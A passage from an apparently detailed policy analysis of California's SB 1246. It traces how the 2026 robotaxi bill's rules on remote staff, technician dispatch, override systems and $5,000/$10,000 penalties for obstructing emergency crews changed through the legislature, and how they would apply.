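| Removing a stopped car | 5 minutes if drivable, 30 if it needs staff or a tow | Same | No general deadline | No general deadline |
| Override | Emergency steering wheel in every car | A system to disable the car, put it in neutral and turn it off | Same for cars with manual controls; remote release for others | No order to install one; remote release for cars without the controls |
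| Penalty for obstruction | $1,000 after 5 minutes, $5,000 after 30, $10,000 for any interference with an emergency | Three steps, from $1,000 to $10,000 | $10,000, only for interference more than 30 minutes after a request for a technician | Up to $10,000, on the same condition |
| Who imposes it | City or county, by an undefined procedure | Same | A court | A court |

The June column is based on the amendments that the Assembly Committee on Transportation recommended on June 22. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance dated the amended bill June 15, which can't be right if the bill already included those amendments.

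The two houses also described the May 18 text differently. The Senate's floor analysis, finished that afternoon, includes a requirement that technicians arrive within 20 minutes at least 90 percent of the time, and it keeps the emergency steering wheel requirement. The Assembly committee's analysis includes neither. The Assembly's account is probably more accurate, because the Senate's still gives March 24 as the date of the latest amendments. But the Assembly's analysis gives the 30-minute penalty as "$30,00", apparently a typo. The Senate Judiciary Committee had listed that penalty as $5,000 in April.

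### The union, the firefighters and the cities

The California branch of SEIU, the service workers' union, sponsored the bill. In its letter to the committees, it argued that the December 2025 blackout had shown the existing rules were inadequate for the number of robotaxis already on the road. It also listed robotaxis that had driven through police standoffs, passed school buses illegally, run over fire hoses and hit children.

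The blackout is good evidence for the bill's staffing rules, because dispatchers waited on hold and cars waited for remote assistants. The other incidents on the list are weaker evidence. For example, a technician who arrives in 10 minutes cannot stop a car from passing a school bus. Senate Judiciary Committee staff also overstated the blackout's effect, writing that it stalled "thousands of Waymo robotaxis" when Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area.

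SEIU was also concerned about jobs. It told the Assembly Committee on Transportation that robotaxis were replacing human drivers in the United States, so the new jobs should be in the United States too. That argument can be a good one even if remote assistants in the United States are no safer than those abroad.

The California Professional Firefighters had opposed the final version of AB 1777 but supported SB 1246 from the start. In its letter, the union wrote that San Francisco's fire department had reported more than 70 cases of interference in 2023, and that every minute a crew spends moving a driverless car is a minute away from the emergency. The second point doesn't depend on the count, which is less useful because Cruise was still operating for most of 2023 and the department's reports have since fallen to about two a month. The firefighters asked for California licenses for remote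 staff, quick removal of cars blocking traffic, and an override. The Assembly cut back all three, but the union was still listed as a supporter on July 1.

The League of California Cities is not on any of the committees' lists through July 1, but by August 19 it supported the bill. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026), its transportation lobbyist argued mainly that existing law did not require companies to provide help at the scene, so local crews could be left to deal with a stalled car. This was the best-supported argument for the bill, because neither AB 1777 nor the DMV's April regulations required a company to send anyone, and on December 20 an ambulance crew had needed someone to come.

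Conklin also wrote that the bill would keep taxpayers from bearing the cost of moving stalled cars. This is an overstatement. The company moves the car if its technician comes quickly, but if firefighters have to push it away themselves, the city gets money only by suing and winning. It may get nothing if they clear the street within half an hour.

### The case for waiting

On June 22, the Assembly Committee on Transportation listed 8 supporters and 36 opponents of the bill. The opponents included Tesla, Zoox, Nuro, truck developers, business groups and the United Spinal Association, which represents people with spinal cord injuries. Waymo is not on any of the lists. It may have relied on the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which led the opposition, to represent it.

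The association wanted the Legislature to let AB 1777 and the DMV's April regulations take effect before adding more rules. It also complained that SB 1246 had "no equivalence anywhere else in the United States", and said its members already trained police and fire crews.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made a similar case in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), a comment sent to Cortese on April 17. It objected that the bill would impose rigid, prescriptive rules instead of performance standards, which set a result and let the company decide how to reach it. The objection fits the staffing ratio and the steering wheel requirement, which prescribed how a company should run its service and build its cars, but not the deadlines for clearing a street, which were performance standards. The Assembly removed both kinds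 of rule from the bill.

The argument for waiting was sound where the bill overlapped with the April regulations. Those regulations already required companies to report stranded cars and write plans for first responders, so there was little point in requiring a second set of reports before anyone had seen the first. But waiting would not show whether companies should have to send technicians, because the regulations did not require it.

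On the day the DMV approved its rules or soon after, Cortese's office said that "regulations alone are not enough" without transparency and enforceable accountability (*Senator Dave Cortese Responds to California DMV Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026).

The late start date gives the opponents a good part of what they asked for. SB 1246's duties begin on July 1, 2028, two years after AB 1777's. However, the statute doesn't require the DMV or anyone else to review those two years before the new duties begin.

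Opponents also warned the Senate Judiciary Committee of a patchwork of local enforcement. This was a fair criticism of the March text, which let each city impose penalties but did not say how. It is less persuasive against the final text, which sets the same duties and maximum penalties statewide, so only cities' willingness to sue will vary.

### How many cars can one person supervise?

In his statement to the committees, Cortese complained that remote staff were "responsible for dozens of vehicles at a time". He was right about Waymo, which had roughly one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars in its national fleet. The March text would have required one for every three robotaxis at all times. Waymo would have needed 277 people for the 829 cars in the blackout area alone, about four times as many as it had on duty for the whole country.

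The Senate and Assembly transportation committees looked for research on how many vehicles one person should monitor. The Senate committee found no agreement, with published estimates ranging from two vehicles per person to twelve. Both committees gave most attention to an experiment by Bogg and Birrell, *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, which examined how well people monitoring simulated automated vehicles understood what was happening and how well they decided when to step in.

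They did best with five vehicles, and five to seven was the workable range. They could handle nine for short periods, but beyond that they missed cases where they should have intervened. With only three, they had too little to do and began to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for a fault and taking control when they didn't need to.

This was awkward for the sponsor because the bill set the ratio at one to three. On May 14, Cortese offered amendments changing it to one to five, the ratio that had worked best in the experiment. The Senate Appropriations Committee recorded the change without giving a reason.

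The researchers tested continuous watching, which they deliberately separated from taking over the driving, so their results did not show that a robotaxi company needs one assistant for every five cars. According to the Senate Transportation Committee, Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars and only answer their requests. One person can handle requests from far more cars than they can watch, as long as the requests don't all come at once.

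Suppose each car asks for help once an hour and each request takes a minute. An assistant with 43 cars is then busy for 43 minutes of the hour, which is heavy but manageable work. If the traffic lights fail and each car asks every five minutes, each car needs 12 minutes of help an hour, so one assistant can keep up with five cars at most. A company that had enough assistants before the lights failed could then have about one-ninth of the number it needs.

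A fixed ratio of one to five would have covered that evening, though the company would have paid most of the staff to sit idle on all other evenings. A company might do better with a reserve it can call in, or with software that sends fewer requests for help, which was part of Waymo's remedy after the blackout. But a company that relies on either should have to show that its approach works in a surge.

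The Assembly Committee on Transportation struck the ratio in June. It reasoned that the same research had found higher ratios were still safe, that the technology would improve, and that a $5,000 penalty for missing the ratio was too heavy for a new industry. The prospect of better technology is a good reason not to write a number into a statute. But the committee overstated the research, an experiment in which performance got worse above nine vehicles. The experiment doesn't support a ratio of one person for 43 vehicles, but it doesn't rule that ratio out either, because it tested a different job.

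The committee also suggested waiting to see how companies complied with the 30-second rule for emergency calls, as the industry association had proposed. That would have been a poor test because the rule covers calls from officials. A company could staff its emergency line well enough to comply while its cars waited in intersections for an assistant.

The enacted text instead requires each company to have enough staff to respond immediately to every request for support, and leaves the company to work out how many that is.

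### Assistants in the Philippines

Waymo disclosed at a U.S. Senate hearing in early 2026 that about half of its remote assistants worked in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Cortese and SEIU worried that people so far away might not know California's traffic laws and that the connection might be slow.

The March text of SB 1246 required everyone in these jobs to work in the United States, hold a California driver's license, and join the state's pull notice program, through which the DMV tells employers about changes in a worker's driving record. Because a person generally has to live in California to get a California license, the rule would have excluded nearly all of Waymo's assistants, including the American ones.

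The Assembly's transportation committee objected that the Supreme Court had been skeptical of state laws that tie jobs to residency. It also argued that remote assistants do not need an American license because they do not drive. The industry had similarly complained in April that the bill treated remote assistants and remote drivers alike.

The distinction makes sense for a slow connection, because a half-second delay matters far more to someone steering than to someone answering a question about a blocked lane. It does less to address the concern about traffic law, though a training requirement would have addressed that more directly than a license.

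In the final text, only remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a license valid for driving in California. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, so the rule does not require it to move its staff in the Philippines. The Legislature apparently forgot to update its findings, which in GovBuddy's copy of the statute still declare that people "providing remote input" to the cars must be physically in the United States.

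### Ten minutes to reach a stalled car

The March text required a technician to reach the scene within 10 minutes of a crash or a first responder's request. Opponents told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this was impossible. On some roads it was, because a driverless truck that breaks down in the desert may be an hour from the nearest person who can fix it.

They argued the point badly, though. They claimed that California has highway exits more than 60 miles apart, but the example in the committee's paper is Exit 50 to Exit 78 on Interstate 40. California numbers its exits by the mile, so those two should be about 28 miles apart. They also compared the deadline with the average Los Angeles commute of nearly 32 minutes. Unlike commuters, who can't choose to live next door to work, a company can station its technicians near its cars.

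In May, Cortese offered a 20-minute standard that allowed a company to be late one time in ten. It dealt with unpredictable traffic better than anything that followed, and many California counties hold ambulance companies to the same kind of standard for the same reason. Rural roads would still have needed a longer limit, but everyone would have had a known time limit to plan for. According to the Assembly, the May 18 text instead told the DMV to set maximum times by January 1, 2028.

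The Assembly Committee on Transportation rejected any maximum, even one chosen by the DMV, because road conditions are too hard to predict. It cited the state's 194,547 police-reported crashes in 2023 and the 87 hours a year that the average Los Angeles driver loses in traffic. The statewide crash total is little evidence of how long one technician would take to cross one city. The traffic delay, spread over about 260 working days, comes to 20 minutes a day, or 10 minutes each way. That is a strong argument against a 10-minute deadline but a much weaker one against a deadline of 30 or 40 minutes, and the committee itself chose 30 minutes as the point where the emergency penalty begins.

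The committee proposed the guidelines that replaced the maximum. It also deleted the general deadlines for moving a stopped car, which would have covered bus lanes, bike lanes, crosswalks and intersections as well as emergency routes. The committee called a $1,000 penalty after five minutes unrealistic in any urban area because technicians could be stuck in traffic, but it overlooked that the deadline applied only if the car could still be driven. San Francisco, which had complained about blocked buses since 2022, lost the most from this deletion. Under the final text, a company pays nothing if its robotaxi holds up a bus for an hour, provided it sent a technician immediately.

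### The emergency steering wheel

The March text would have required an emergency steering wheel that first responders, technicians and tow operators could reach and use. This requirement suited Waymo's cars, which already had a manual override, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, but it would have kept Zoox's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel, off the road.

The California Highway Patrol would have had to approve every override system. Senate staff expected this and related work to cost the agency millions of dollars a year, perhaps more than it could recover in fees.

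Federal law could also override SB 1246. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the U.S. House in February, would allow some autonomous vehicles to have no manual controls and would override state laws on autonomous vehicles altogether. In April, California's Senate Judiciary Committee thought the Act too uncertain to worry about. In June, the Assembly's committee was more cautious, pointing to the federal vehicle safety law already in force.

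By its account, the May 18 text no longer required the steering wheel, only a way to disable the car, put it in neutral and switch it off, after which firefighters could push it. The June amendments kept that requirement for cars with manual controls. For cars without them, remote staff had to be able to release the car for pushing, move it as an official directed, or turn it off. The version that passed in August kept the rule about remote staff but dropped the requirement that companies install an override. The state's police training commission will certify the companies' override training instead of the highway patrol.

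### From three penalties to one

In March, the bill set escalating penalties for cars that got in the way. The company would owe $1,000 if a drivable car blocked traffic for more than five minutes, and $5,000 if any commercial autonomous vehicle did so for more than 30 minutes. It would owe $10,000, with no grace period, if a car obstructed or interfered with an emergency.

Other breaches, such as having too few remote staff or violating the company's permit, cost $5,000 each. Three violations would have allowed the DMV or the CPUC to suspend the permit or cut the fleet, but the enacted text has no such clause.

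In June, the Assembly's transportation committee removed the two lower penalty steps and added a 30-minute delay to the top one. It said it recognized the concern about cars stranded in an active emergency, which explains why it kept the top penalty. It didn't explain the length of the delay, which probably came from the deleted rule on cars that needed a tow.

The amendments also changed when the 30 minutes begin. Under the deleted rule, they began when the company or someone else detected the obstruction. Under the new rule, they begin when an official asks for a technician, so the period never starts if the crew is too busy to ask.

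During the blackout, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance headed to Natoma Street. Under the March text, the company would have faced a $10,000 penalty as soon as the car got in the way. Under the final text, it would have faced the penalty only if the car was still in the way more than 30 minutes after city staff called at 5:28 p.m. to have it moved. This assumes the call counted as a request for a technician, which is what starts the 30 minutes.

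### Why a judge decides

Cortese and SEIU had wanted cities to collect the penalties much as they collect traffic fines. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee told them that the bill did not do this. Civil penalties generally go through a court, and a judge would probably conclude that the bill did not let a city impose them on its own. The committee suggested that Cortese spell out the procedure.

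He could have done so by creating a local hearing process. Instead, the Assembly Judiciary Committee asked for amendments that would have a court impose the penalties and let only a city attorney or county counsel bring the case. The transportation committee's June analysis relayed the request without giving the reasons. The change settled the question that the Senate's staff had raised, and it meant that a judge from outside the city that stood to receive the money would decide the companies' cases.

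It also avoided the Judicial Council's objection to the tickets in AB 1777, because companies are normal defendants in civil lawsuits. The council is not on any of the lists of SB 1246's opponents.

The drawback is that a city attorney has to gather the dispatch records, file a complaint and perhaps argue about the delay for months, for at most $10,000 per car. A small city may decide that a single blocked fire engine is not worth the work. After the Assembly vote, SEIU's Northern California local still told its members in SEIU 1021's *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer* (2026) that the bill would "empower local jurisdictions to impose fines", although by then it only let them ask a judge to impose one.

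### The last changes

The June version would also have let a city attorney seek $5,000 for a violation of a company's permit or of any regulation authorizing its operations. This provision attracted little attention, but the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance called the expansion significant and "maybe unprecedented" for vehicles that operate under DMV permits alone.

The June version of SB 1246 would have let cities enforce state rules. The DMV's deployment regulations include the 30-second limit for emergency calls, so San Francisco could have sued a company that left a dispatcher on hold, without waiting for the DMV to act. The enacted text limits the $5,000 penalty to violations of section 38801, which covers sending technicians and reporting fleetwide failures. This was probably the most important loss for cities after June, and the analyses do not explain it.

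Two other changes followed the committee's advice. It had warned that the June definition of a fleetwide emergency would cover problems with only a few cars, and that dispatchers could be overwhelmed by notifications. The final definition requires a shared failure affecting "a substantial number" of a company's cars in one local area. The committee had also called it arbitrary to accept outside technicians only from firms that employ at least 50 of them, since a smaller tow company might be closer. The final text also allows tow operators that already work for the police or a transport agency.

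The penalty amounts also became more flexible. The transportation committee's draft fixed them at $5,000 and $10,000. By July 1 these were maximums, and the enacted text adds a list of circumstances the judge must weigh.

### The votes and the signature

SB 1246 passed the Senate's transportation committee 8 to 3 on April 7 and its judiciary committee 9 to 3 two weeks later. Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco, cast one of the three votes against it in the judiciary committee. The Senate approved the bill 27 to 9 on May 27, with the one-to-five ratio still in it.

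The Assembly's transportation committee, which had let Cortese's SB 915 die two years earlier, took up the bill on June 22. The communications committee approved it on July 1, the day AB 1777's emergency duties took effect. Cortese still complained about California licenses and staff responsible for dozens of cars in his statement in that committee's analysis, though the bill no longer required the license or set a ratio of staff to cars.

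In August, SB 1246 got through the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file, the list of costly bills that the committee decides on together, as Senator Dave Cortese's office announced in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances*. The full Assembly passed it 65 to 11 on August 30. CalMatters lists one minute of floor discussion. The Assembly had removed most of the bill's requirements, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day, 28 to 7, with one more vote in favor and two fewer against than in its earlier vote.

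Newsom signed SB 1246 on September 30 as Chapter 1021 of the 2026 statutes. GovBuddy's list of final actions shows his approval but no signing message. His earlier vetoes give some idea of what he may have wanted. He vetoed AB 3061, the 2024 reporting bill, because he considered its timeline "infeasible for the DMV". That year he also vetoed a bill to require human safety operators in heavy autonomous trucks, and complained that its supporters had not accepted his office's amendments. When SB 1246 reached him, its start date was 21 months away and it had far fewer duties for the state to oversee.

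## What SB 1246 requires and when the fine applies

SB 1246 is Chapter 1021 of California's Statutes of 2026. It rewrites section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, adds section 38754 on remote drivers, and creates a chapter (sections 38800 to 38807) on technicians, training, records and penalties. These provisions all start on July 1, 2028. GovBuddy reproduces the final text, but the summary at the top of its page describes the March version, including the staffing ratio that the Assembly removed.

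Who can enforce a duty depends on where it appears in the code. Cities can seek money for violations of section 38801 and for long obstructions of emergency crews, but they must rely on the DMV to enforce the other duties.

| Section | What the company must do | What a city can ask a court for |
|---|---|---|
| 38751 | Answer emergency calls, act on geofencing messages and acknowledge them, and have enough remote staff and network capacity | Nothing |
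| 38754 | Use remote drivers who are in the United States and hold a license valid in California | Nothing |
| 38801 | Send technicians immediately and tell cities about fleetwide failures | Up to $5,000 per violation |
| 38803 | Give remote staff a way to release, move or switch off cars without manual controls | Nothing |
| 38805 | Keep records and send them to the DMV every quarter | Nothing |
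| 38806 | Get a car out of the way within 30 minutes of a request for a technician | Up to $10,000 per car |

SFCTA told its readers that "other violations" carry fines of up to $5,000, which is true only of section 38801.

### Remote staff and network capacity

The new section 38751 keeps AB 1777's requirements for the hotline, the voice device, the override and geofencing. It also requires a company to acknowledge a geofencing message within two minutes. AB 1777 has no such requirement, so a dispatcher who sends a message today may never learn whether anyone received it.

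The company must also have enough remote staff to respond immediately to all calls or incidents "for which their support is requested". The text does not specify who must make the request. The natural reading seems to be that a car's own software can make it. If so, a queue like the one during the December 2025 blackout would violate the section.

SB 1246 makes an exception when "broader failures in telecommunications infrastructure" outside a company's control interrupt a car's cellular connection. Waymo attributed the blackout stops to a backlog of requests, not to the network, so the exception would probably not have covered them. After a large earthquake, though, the exception might cover most of a company's fleet, when fire crews would have the least time to deal with stalled cars.

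The company must also secure enough network capacity for the largest number of remote sessions it might need at once, because staff can't help without a connection. The company determines that number through its own hazard analysis and planning, so a low estimate would make the duty easier to meet. After December 2025, however, a company would find it hard to defend an analysis that ignored a citywide power failure.

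AB 1777's compliance certificate will cover the new staffing and capacity duties in subdivision (b), but it will still leave out geofencing, including the two-minute acknowledgment.

Section 38754 requires remote drivers to hold a license that is "valid for operation in California" and of the right class for the vehicle, though SFCTA described it as requiring a U.S. license. An Arizona license would be enough for an ordinary car.

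### When a company must send a technician

Section 38801 requires a company to send a technician immediately when an emergency response official or a 911 dispatch center asks for one. The company must also send one immediately, without being asked, when it learns "electronically or otherwise" of a crash or other incident that has immobilized the car, obstructed traffic or emergency access, created a hazard, or made on-site help necessary. Since section 38751 already requires the company to monitor every car continuously, it will often learn of an incident from the car itself.

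This makes the $5,000 penalty much broader than the $10,000 one. It can apply without an emergency, such as when a stalled car blocks a bus and the company does not send anyone. It can also apply at a fire where the crew was too busy to call.

The duty to send someone when a car obstructs traffic may be too broad if read literally. It would cover a car that waits two minutes at a dark traffic light. Waymo would have had to send a technician to each of its 1,593 stops in the blackout, and the penalties for not doing so could have reached almost $8 million. Nearly all of those stops ended without anyone going to the car. A judge would probably decide that a short wait is not an "incident", or impose no penalty for it, but the statute sets no minimum duration.

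"Immediately" applies to sending the technician, not to the technician's arrival, so a company can comply by promptly sending someone who is 40 minutes away. A company would have a weaker excuse if all its technicians were busy, because the section makes it responsible for having enough of them "through its staffing and assignments".

Under subdivision (b), an official may ask for a technician after determining that a remote driver or assistant is "unable to reasonably address" the problem. Subdivision (a) has no such condition. A company could argue that a fire captain's request was invalid if the captain asked for a technician before the remote assistant had tried anything. The argument is weak because the official, not the company, makes that determination. Still, a careful captain would first ask the assistant to move the car and, if that failed, ask for a technician on the same call.

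The technician the company sends must have the authority to deal with officials and the ability to move the car, so sending someone just to look at the car and phone the office does not satisfy the section.

### When many cars fail together

Section 38801 also covers failures that come from shared software, communications, navigation or another shared operational system. To be covered, a failure must leave, or be likely to leave, a substantial number of the company's cars in a local area unable to drive safely.

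If such a failure may create a traffic hazard or delay emergency crews, the company must immediately tell the affected cities and counties, including their dispatchers, where the cars are and what condition they are in. It must also send technicians, where appropriate, to cars its remote staff cannot recover.

San Francisco did not have this information during the blackout. Dispatchers learned about stalled cars one at a time, mostly from people who came across them. With a list of locations, they could have sent ambulances down different streets.

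It is uncertain whether the blackout would have met the definition. The cars stopped because they all depended on the same small group of remote assistants, which looks like a shared operational system, but the initial failure was at a PG&E substation and Waymo's software kept running. The July 4 fireworks are a harder case because some cars stalled when their batteries ran out in heavy traffic, and a company could say that no shared system had failed.

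### The DMV's response-time guidelines

Section 38802 gives the DMV until July 1, 2028 to adopt its guidelines on how soon a technician should arrive. Besides location, traffic and fleet size, the department must consider how serious the incident is, whether it is on an evacuation route, and whether a company has enough technicians for several incidents at once.

The DMV's deadline for the guidelines is the day the whole chapter takes effect. The DMV can start work earlier, and probably has to, but companies may not see the final guidelines until the day they have to start sending technicians. A company that needs to lease garages and hire people will want a draft well before then.

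The guidelines carry no penalty of their own, but they could help either side in court. Suppose the DMV recommends 20 minutes in a city center and 45 minutes on rural highways. A technician who takes 40 minutes to reach a brush fire on a rural highway is within the guideline, but the county can still sue because the car has been in the way for more than 30 minutes since the request. The company would cite the guideline to argue for a small fine or none. If the same delay happened in a city center, the city would cite the 20-minute guideline against the company.

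California's Administrative Procedure Act may slow the DMV's work on the guidelines. The act bars state agencies from using a guideline as a general rule unless they adopt it as a regulation, with public notice and comment. A response-time standard for every robotaxi company looks like a general rule, and SB 1246 does not exempt it from the act. The DMV could also write response times into its permit regulations, as it did with AB 1777's duties, and then restrict a company that responded too slowly. Companies would surely object that the Legislature had considered binding response times and dropped them.

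### Cars without a steering wheel

Section 38803 applies to commercial autonomous vehicles without manual controls, such as Zoox's robotaxi. Remote staff must be able to move the car as an official directs, put it in neutral so that officials can push it, or turn it off and keep it still. The "or" is a weakness, as it was in AB 1777, because turning a car off leaves it where it is. Unlike AB 1777, section 38803 addresses this in the next subdivision, which requires the company to immediately send a technician or a tow operator, as the official requests, if the car cannot be relocated in these ways.

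The description of the cars covers a vehicle "not equipped with" manual controls such as a steering wheel, pedals "and a manual override system", so it is unclear whether it includes a car with a steering wheel but no override.

The section also bars the DMV from permitting the deployment of any vehicle that does not comply. For a company like Zoox, this is a far bigger threat than a $10,000 penalty. The text doesn't make clear whether the DMV must withdraw an existing permit or only refuse a new one, which matters because deployment permits have no end date.

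### Training and records

Section 38804 requires the Commission on Peace Officer Standards and Training (POST), which sets training standards for California's police, to write uniform requirements for the override training that companies provide and to certify each company's course. POST may charge the companies for the cost. This is the first real response to San Francisco's complaint that every company ran its own course.

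POST must also create a voluntary course on autonomous vehicles, for law enforcement officers only, under a new section of the Penal Code. The course must cover how to use overrides and issue notices of noncompliance, and POST must consult the State Fire Marshal's office about it. Firefighters will get override training from the companies, and POST, a police commission, will decide whether that training is adequate. SB 1246 sets no deadline for POST to finish either task.

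Section 38805 requires companies to record how long their technicians take to respond and how the companies handled fleetwide failures, emergencies, immobilizations, obstructions, crashes and officials' requests. The DMV gets these records every quarter and must publish summary statistics for each company on its website. It may share the records with the CPUC.

These records should be more complete than the reports companies file under the April 2026 regulations. Section 38805 lists obstructions separately from immobilizations, so a car that blocks a lane and then drives on by itself should count. But the DMV does not have to break down its statistics by city or publish how long callers waited on hold. Cities also have no automatic right to the underlying records, though a city that sues could demand them from the company as evidence.

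### The conditions for the $10,000 penalty

A company can owe the larger penalty only if all of these conditions are met:

- **A commercial vehicle.** The car is operating as a commercial vehicle, which under section 260 of the Vehicle Code includes one used to carry people for pay. An empty robotaxi between paying customers should qualify. A company that gives only free rides during testing might argue that its cars do not.
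- **An emergency or police operation.** The car causes an obstruction during an emergency or a law enforcement operation, or interferes with one in some other way. The police operation does not have to be an emergency.
- **A request.** An emergency response official has asked for a technician.
- **More than 30 minutes.** The obstruction or interference continues for more than 30 minutes after that request.
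- **A lawsuit.** A city attorney or county counsel sues on behalf of the city or county where it happened.
- **A judge's decision.** The court decides to impose a penalty, of any amount up to $10,000 for each car.

The company can be fined even if it has met all its other duties. If it sends a technician at once and the technician gets stuck in traffic, it has complied with section 38801 but can still owe up to $10,000. This fine is the closest the law comes to penalizing the obstruction itself.

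The condition on emergencies can be read in two ways. It refers to a car that "causes an obstruction during" an emergency event. In a blackout or earthquake that affects the whole city, the city could argue that this covers a robotaxi blocking any street, even if no fire engine needs to get past. A company would argue that the obstruction must get in responders' way, as the next words, "or that otherwise causes interference with", suggest.

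The fire department documented three cars that got in its way on December 20, 2025, so on the narrower reading Waymo could have owed at most $30,000. On the broader reading, every car that someone had to retrieve might have counted. There were up to 64 of those, which would have brought the maximum to $640,000. On either reading, the fine would have applied only if an official had asked for a technician and then waited more than 30 minutes.

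### A robotaxi in front of a fire station

Suppose that on a weekday in August 2028 a robotaxi stops across the exit of a fire station at 2:00 p.m. The engine inside is needed at a building fire that will keep crews busy until evening. The captain uses the car's voice device, but the remote assistant cannot get the car to move. The captain asks for a technician at 2:04, so the 30 minutes end at 2:34.

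If the technician moves the car at 2:30, the $10,000 penalty cannot apply. The car blocked the engine for half an hour, but only 26 minutes of that came after the request. If the technician moves it at 2:41, 37 minutes after the request, the city can sue for up to $10,000.

If the company does not send the technician until 2:19, it commits a separate violation of section 38801, no matter when the car moves.

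| Technician sent | Car moved | Up to $5,000 for late dispatch | Up to $10,000 for obstruction | Most the company could owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:04 | 2:30 | No | No | $0 |
| 2:04 | 2:41 | No | Yes | $10,000 |
| 2:19 | 2:30 | Yes | No | $5,000 |
| 2:19 | 2:41 | Yes | Yes | $15,000 |

The last row assumes that a court can impose both penalties for one event. Section 38806 does not forbid this, though the company would probably argue that it was being punished twice.

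If the crew stops waiting for the technician and pushes the car aside at 2:20, the obstruction ends then and the larger penalty cannot apply, which would save the company up to $10,000.

The 12 cars outside the station were all still in the way at 2:41, so the maximum fine for obstruction is $120,000, or $10,000 per car. The judge has to consider each car separately. If seven had driven off by 2:34, the maximum would fall to $50,000. The company might also argue that a car trapped behind another robotaxi did not "cause" the obstruction.

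The smaller penalties are harder to count. If the company sends its technicians late after one call about all 12 cars, that may count as one violation or 12. The maximum total would be $125,000 for one violation or $180,000 for 12. The captain could help the city's case by naming every car in the request.

Twelve stalled cars might also count as a fleetwide failure, which the company would have to report to the city immediately. But twelve is about 1.4 percent of the 829 cars Waymo had in the area of the December blackout, and a company could reasonably deny that this is a "substantial number".

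### Who can start the 30 minutes, and when

The 30 minutes don't begin without a request for a technician, no matter how long a car has blocked an ambulance. The October headlines would have misled most readers about when the time starts. Moon and IBTimes UK both described a penalty for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes, and neither mentioned the request.

Any emergency response official can make the request. A private ambulance crew should count, because the definition covers "emergency medical personnel" without requiring a public employer. A passenger, a bus driver or a hospital security guard probably cannot start the period, but they can call 911, and a dispatcher can then make the request.

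Only the new chapter adds traffic and parking staff. Section 38751 keeps AB 1777's shorter list, so a parking officer will be able to ask for a technician but may not be able to send a geofencing message.

Mayor Daniel Lurie might qualify as an official because the definition is open-ended, but this is doubtful. A message like the one he texted during the blackout would also have to count as a request for a technician, so officials would do better to use the word "technician."

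How officials make contact matters less. They "may" use the emergency telephone line or the voice device, and that wording does not obviously rule out a text message or email. A recorded line gives the city better proof of the time of contact.

The most serious problem arises when a caller is put on hold. The 30-minute period begins at "the moment" an official requests a technician, and a dispatcher on hold has not yet requested one. In a case like the Grant Avenue call during the blackout, the company could argue that the 30 minutes had not started. A company that answers late would then get more time to move its car before the penalty applies.

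A court might reject this because it would reward the company for breaking the 30-second rule. The court could treat the call itself as the request, or count the wait against the company when setting the fine. The Legislature could have avoided the question by starting the period when the official places the call. Until a court decides, a crew near the car should use the voice device while the dispatcher waits on the telephone.

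### What the penalties leave out

Under SB 1246, a company does not owe a city money for taking ten minutes to answer the emergency line or for ignoring a geofencing message. The requirements for both are in section 38751, which the lawsuits do not cover. The DMV can act on violations through the company's permit.

Under section 38806, a violation of "this chapter" is not a crime, but section 38751 is in a different chapter. Breaking the Vehicle Code is generally an infraction unless the code provides otherwise (section 40000.1), so a police officer might try to ticket a company for leaving an emergency call unanswered. The Legislature probably did not intend this, since it removed traffic tickets from AB 1777 at the courts' request, and the fine would be small anyway.

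The larger omission is that the $10,000 penalty doesn't cover short obstructions. A robotaxi company avoids it if its car is gone within half an hour of a request, even if the car delayed an ambulance. Section 21806 gives human drivers no such grace period. In a fast-growing fire, most of the harm occurs well before the half hour is up.

The office of Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, cited a car that got stranded near an active grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025 (*Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*). Nobody could redirect it, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it. Even if the officer had asked for a technician at the start, the delay might not have exceeded the 30-minute limit. The $5,000 penalty would fit that case better, because the company would have had to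 send someone as soon as it knew that its car was stuck.

### What happens in court

A city can sue over events within its limits, and a county can sue over events in its unincorporated areas. The Attorney General, district attorneys and the highway patrol cannot sue under the section.

This division will not always match who provides fire protection, because many California cities rely on the county or a separate fire district. If a robotaxi blocks a county engine inside such a city, the city can sue and collect the penalty but the county cannot, even though the delayed crew is the county's. If the city decides not to sue, the fire department has no claim of its own under SB 1246.

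The judge must consider the violation's severity, duration and consequences, whether it interfered with responders or traffic, and whether it was isolated or repeated. The judge may also consider causes beyond the company's reasonable control that contributed materially to the violation. A flooded road that stopped the technician would be a good excuse, but ordinary rush-hour traffic would not, since a company can plan for it.

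All of this affects both whether the company pays anything and how much. Section 38806 sets no minimum penalty and doesn't provide for the city's legal fees, so a city could win and still lose money. A city will have a stronger reason to sue when it can combine several cars or incidents in one case, and repeated violations also count against the company.

Under the section, cities keep their "other enforcement authorities," including the power to issue parking tickets. The section does not give San Francisco a new power to charge the cost recovery fee that Connie Chan proposed, because section 21 still limits local fees.

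### SB 1315, the bill with the missing chapter

SB 1246 ends with a clause about another bill, SB 1315, by Senator Christopher Cabaldon. The two bills have little in common. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1315* (2026), Cabaldon's bill was about driver-assistance systems, which help a person who remains responsible for the driving. It would have required manufacturers to let drivers turn these systems off wherever they had previously been able to drive manually.

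The two bills were connected because both divided the same part of the Vehicle Code into chapters but gave the first chapter different names: "General Provisions" in SB 1246 and "Autonomous Vehicles" in SB 1315. Under the clause, Cabaldon's heading would be used if his bill became law in time. The clause did not affect the provisions on technicians or penalties.

SB 1315 did not become law. An Assembly committee approved it 15 to 0 on August 13, but on August 30, the day the Assembly passed SB 1246, Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote. CalMatters' *SB 1315* (2026) also lists this as the bill's final action. The legislative session ended that week, according to Fitzgerald's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here's what they passed* (2026). SB 1246's new chapter is Chapter 3, and the code has no Chapter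 2, because that number was meant for Cabaldon's rules.

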